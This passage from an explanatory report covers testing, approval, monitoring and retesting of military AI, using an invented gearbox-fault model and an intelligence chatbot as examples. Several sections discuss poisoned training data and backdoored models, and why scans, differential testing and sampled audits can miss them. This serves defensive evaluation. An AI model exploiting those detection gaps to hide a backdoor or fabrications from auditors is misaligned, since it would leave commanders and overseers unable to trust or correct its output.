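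| 6. Monitoring | Error counts, changes in inputs, audits of samples | Named officer with power to switch the system off | No working way to return to older methods |
| 7. Changes | Old tests repeated, plus tests of whatever changed | The people who decided at gates 3 and 4 | New errors in important cases |

A low-consequence use can go through most of these gates in a day with standard paperwork. For a high-consequence use, a failure at any gate sends the system back to its developers or restricts what the unit may do with it. Because a security team will sometimes find nothing suspicious in a poisoned model, the fifth and sixth gates have to limit the damage even when the system has passed all the earlier ones.

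Courtney proposes an "AI bill of materials" that would contain much of the evidence. It would list the training data, any downloaded models inside the system, the software it depends on and the results of simulated attacks, and any service that adopted the model would receive it too. He is frustrated that if the Air Force certified a model for aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would start testing from scratch. Much of that repeated work is unnecessary because the model's history does not change. But the turbines run at sea under different loads, so the Navy still needs its own results at the third gate.

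### The gearbox model

If the squadron stops inspecting gearboxes that the invented model passes, the model belongs in the high group. If mechanics still do every inspection and use the model only to find extra faults, a fault the model misses leaves the crew no worse off than before, and the model moves to the middle group.

The data record shows how few of the examples come from deserts, and the test agency confirms that the model is weak there. With a pass mark of 90%, the commander can consider the model only for temperate bases, where it detected 92% of faults, and only if the tests there included enough faults to support that figure. To find doubtful "healthy" labels, the security team retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out a different supplier's records each time. If mechanics can't explain 50 of these labels, the developers remove those records and retrain the model, which then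 goes back to the third gate.

The first stage of limited use is silent running. The model scores every gearbox, but mechanics ignore the scores and inspect as they always have. With 100 faults a year, this would add about 95 temperate cases and five desert ones to the evidence. It would also produce records that the model's advice has not distorted. In the second stage, mechanics do their usual inspections and also open the gearboxes that the model flags. The commander cuts back scheduled inspections only in the third stage, and only at temperate bases and for the sensors that the tests covered.

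An officer then monitors the oil temperatures, flag rates and faults that mechanics find at each overhaul. If the squadron receives orders to move to a desert, the permission to skip inspections ends the day the squadron leaves. The officer doesn't have to wait for the detection rate to fall, a change that people might not notice until a gearbox failed.

### The intelligence chatbot

Suppose an intelligence unit wants to use a chatbot to answer questions about foreign ships. A company provides the underlying model through its own interface and does not disclose the training data. Using the chatbot to reformat an unimportant memo belongs in the low group, but using it to say what a ship is carrying belongs in the high group because other people may send troops based on the answer.

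The second gate stops this use immediately because the unit can't compare the training data with the questions it will ask. The unit can still inspect the documents that the chatbot searches, and it should record who can add to them. The commander has to accept the lack of evidence about the training data and compensate with tighter limits on use.

The third gate therefore takes more work than it did for the gearbox model. Testers write questions from old cases whose answers the unit knows. They then reword the questions, remove some supporting documents and add contradictory ones. They count fabricated statements separately from small mistakes. They also record whether the chatbot's answers flag a lack of evidence, because analysts most need a warning in those cases.

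At the fourth gate, the security team cannot run a scanner that needs the model's files, but it can send the same questions to models from two companies and examine where their answers differ. Department of Defense testers know this method, which the manual calls differential testing. The comparison is practical because GenAI.mil offers models from three companies. It would miss a falsehood that both companies collected from the same web pages, and it would almost certainly miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the questions.

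If the commander goes ahead, the unit should use the chatbot first in exercises and then for background research. An analyst would have to open the original source for every fact that matters to a decision. Any report containing the chatbot's work would carry a label that survives reformatting, so an officer planning to board a ship can see where the central claim came from. The unit would not launch an operation based on an answer that no person had traced to its source.

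The monitoring officer also has to choose how many answers to audit. Suppose the unit gets 2,000 answers a month, and 20 of them contain a serious fabrication. If auditors check a random 10% of the answers and recognise every fabrication they see, they will find two on average. The chance that they find none is about

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

One clean month is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. The officer would learn more by auditing every answer that feeds into an operation and a sample of the rest.

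### When a supplier will not disclose its training data

Under the manual, testers should help write contract terms that give access to training data, trained models and training methods. Such terms are feasible for a gearbox model that a contractor builds to order. They are much harder to get for a commercial language model, whose maker sells the same product to millions of other customers and may regard its data as a trade secret. The manual's rules also don't cover commercial language models.

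Goussac and Liivoja report in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that contracts and property rights can prevent companies from sharing test results with states. A company may have far more performance data than its military customer. The AI Now Institute argues that company secrecy about how a model works and military secrecy about its use together keep outsiders from checking either.

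A buyer who can't see the data can ask the company to let a few cleared inspectors examine samples on its premises. The company could also describe its sources, when collection ended and how it filtered the material, and accept penalties if the description proves false. To test for backdoors, it could run the buyer's scanner on its own computers with an inspector present. The contract should also guarantee the buyer notice of updates, access to the previous version and the right to share test results within the government.

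An inspector who reads 1,000 documents from a collection of a billion will learn something about its quality but will almost certainly not find any of 250 poisoned ones. A promise backed by penalties gives the company a reason to look harder, though it may not know about the poison either. The right to keep an old version is simpler to enforce and protects the buyer against a bad update.

A buyer can demand more from a supplier if it can switch to another. The Department of War strategy helps by requiring systems whose components the department can replace without the main contractor's help. But the strategy also makes speed of delivery a primary criterion, which weakens the department's position because a company can say that inspections would delay the release. If every supplier refuses the department's demands, the remaining option is to restrict the model to uses where its mistakes would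 do little harm.

The strategy also directs the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military applications. A company may restrict a use for political reasons, but it may also believe the model is not reliable enough for the task. Buyers who remove the restriction should still ask for the test results behind it.

### Testing again after an update

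Goussac and Liivoja observe that armed forces buy much of their AI more as a service than as a finished product, because suppliers keep changing it. An approval applies only to the version testers examined. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, because training involves random choices, and the manual tells testers to plan for this.

The basic method is regression testing, which CIGI describes as a check that changes have not introduced new faults or made performance worse. Testers give the old and new versions the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the invented chatbot's old version gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The company could fairly advertise 20% fewer errors. But the comparison might show that the new version corrected 35 old errors and made 25 new ones:

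50 − 35 + 25 = 40.

Those 25 matter because analysts may have learned which of the old version's answers to distrust. If several of the 25 concern ships' cargoes, the unit should keep the old version for that task, even though the new one is better on average. Testers should also keep some new questions hidden from the company for each update, because a company that has seen the old questions can tune its model to them.

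Some changes need more than a regression test. A new sensor or a new country alters the conditions of use, so testers have to collect examples under the new conditions. Any retraining renews the risk of poisoning, since the new data may include unscreened records. When somebody changes the documents that a chatbot searches, the model's supplier has no update to announce, so the unit has to track those changes itself.

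Courtney recommends automatic monitoring, a new review of the Pentagon's priority projects every quarter and an annual update of the safety case for every system in service. Scheduled reviews are useful for catching gradual changes, but they are a poor substitute for testing each update when it arrives, especially if new models arrive 30 days after their release. Automated testing can keep up with that pace for low-consequence uses, where testers need only run a standard set of questions overnight. Where a system's output could lead to troops boarding a ship, the unit can keep using the old version until people have read the new version's answers.

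### The dispute over speed

The case for speed rests partly on safety. If the gearbox model finds faults that mechanics miss, helicopters keep flying with those faults while the model is being tested. In a war like Ukraine's, where drone tactics change within months, a model that waits six months for network approval may be out of date when it arrives. Slow approval would also have delayed the retrained versions of Project Maven's algorithms and kept the brittle ones in use longer.

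The Department of War argues that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than what it calls "imperfect alignment". It does not show how it compared the two dangers. It wants units to try systems in the field and send feedback within days.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose existing inspections catch 70 of every 100 faults. A model that works catches 90, but one that turns out to be brittle catches 52. If the squadron replaces its inspections with an untested model, it gains 20 faults or loses 18. With p for the chance that the model works, the average result is an improvement if

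20p − 18(1 − p) > 0, or p > 18 ÷ 38 ≈ 47%.

The squadron can add the model to its existing inspections instead of replacing them or waiting. Mechanics would have to open as many as 585 flagged gearboxes a year, but the squadron should catch at least 70 faults whether or not the model works, as long as the mechanics stay as careful as before. If the only options were replacing the inspections and waiting, an officer who thought the model slightly more likely to work than not would deploy it. The harm from delay is a good reason to start limited use early, but a much weaker reason to remove an existing safeguard.

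Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an AI race does not justify lower standards. They point out that American engineers developed methods for judging nuclear risks during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that those methods still shape the standards for defence systems. In their view, rushing unreliable AI into service could put the United States at a disadvantage, because it would give adversaries more weaknesses to exploit and lead commanders into mistakes. They do not measure how often this has happened, so their conclusion is a forecast, as is the opposing claim that faster deployment brings an advantage.

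Much of the disagreement depends on whether users will notice a failure. Developers learn quickly from field trials when a chatbot crashes or a drone loses its target, so the strategy's emphasis on learning from failure is sensible in those cases. They learn much less about a gearbox that the model wrongly passes, because nobody opens it, or about a backdoor that stays dormant until a war. The calculation above also doesn't account for an enemy who chooses when the failures happen.

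To save time without dropping tests, GAO recommends that weapons programmes involve testers when they first plan a purchase, test repeatedly as the system develops and use digital copies of equipment in some trials. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the GAO review's 13 recommendations and partly with five. For a gearbox model, early involvement would mean asking for desert records before the contractor had trained anything. Testers who first saw the model a month before deployment could discover that desert data was missing, but would have no time to collect six years of it.
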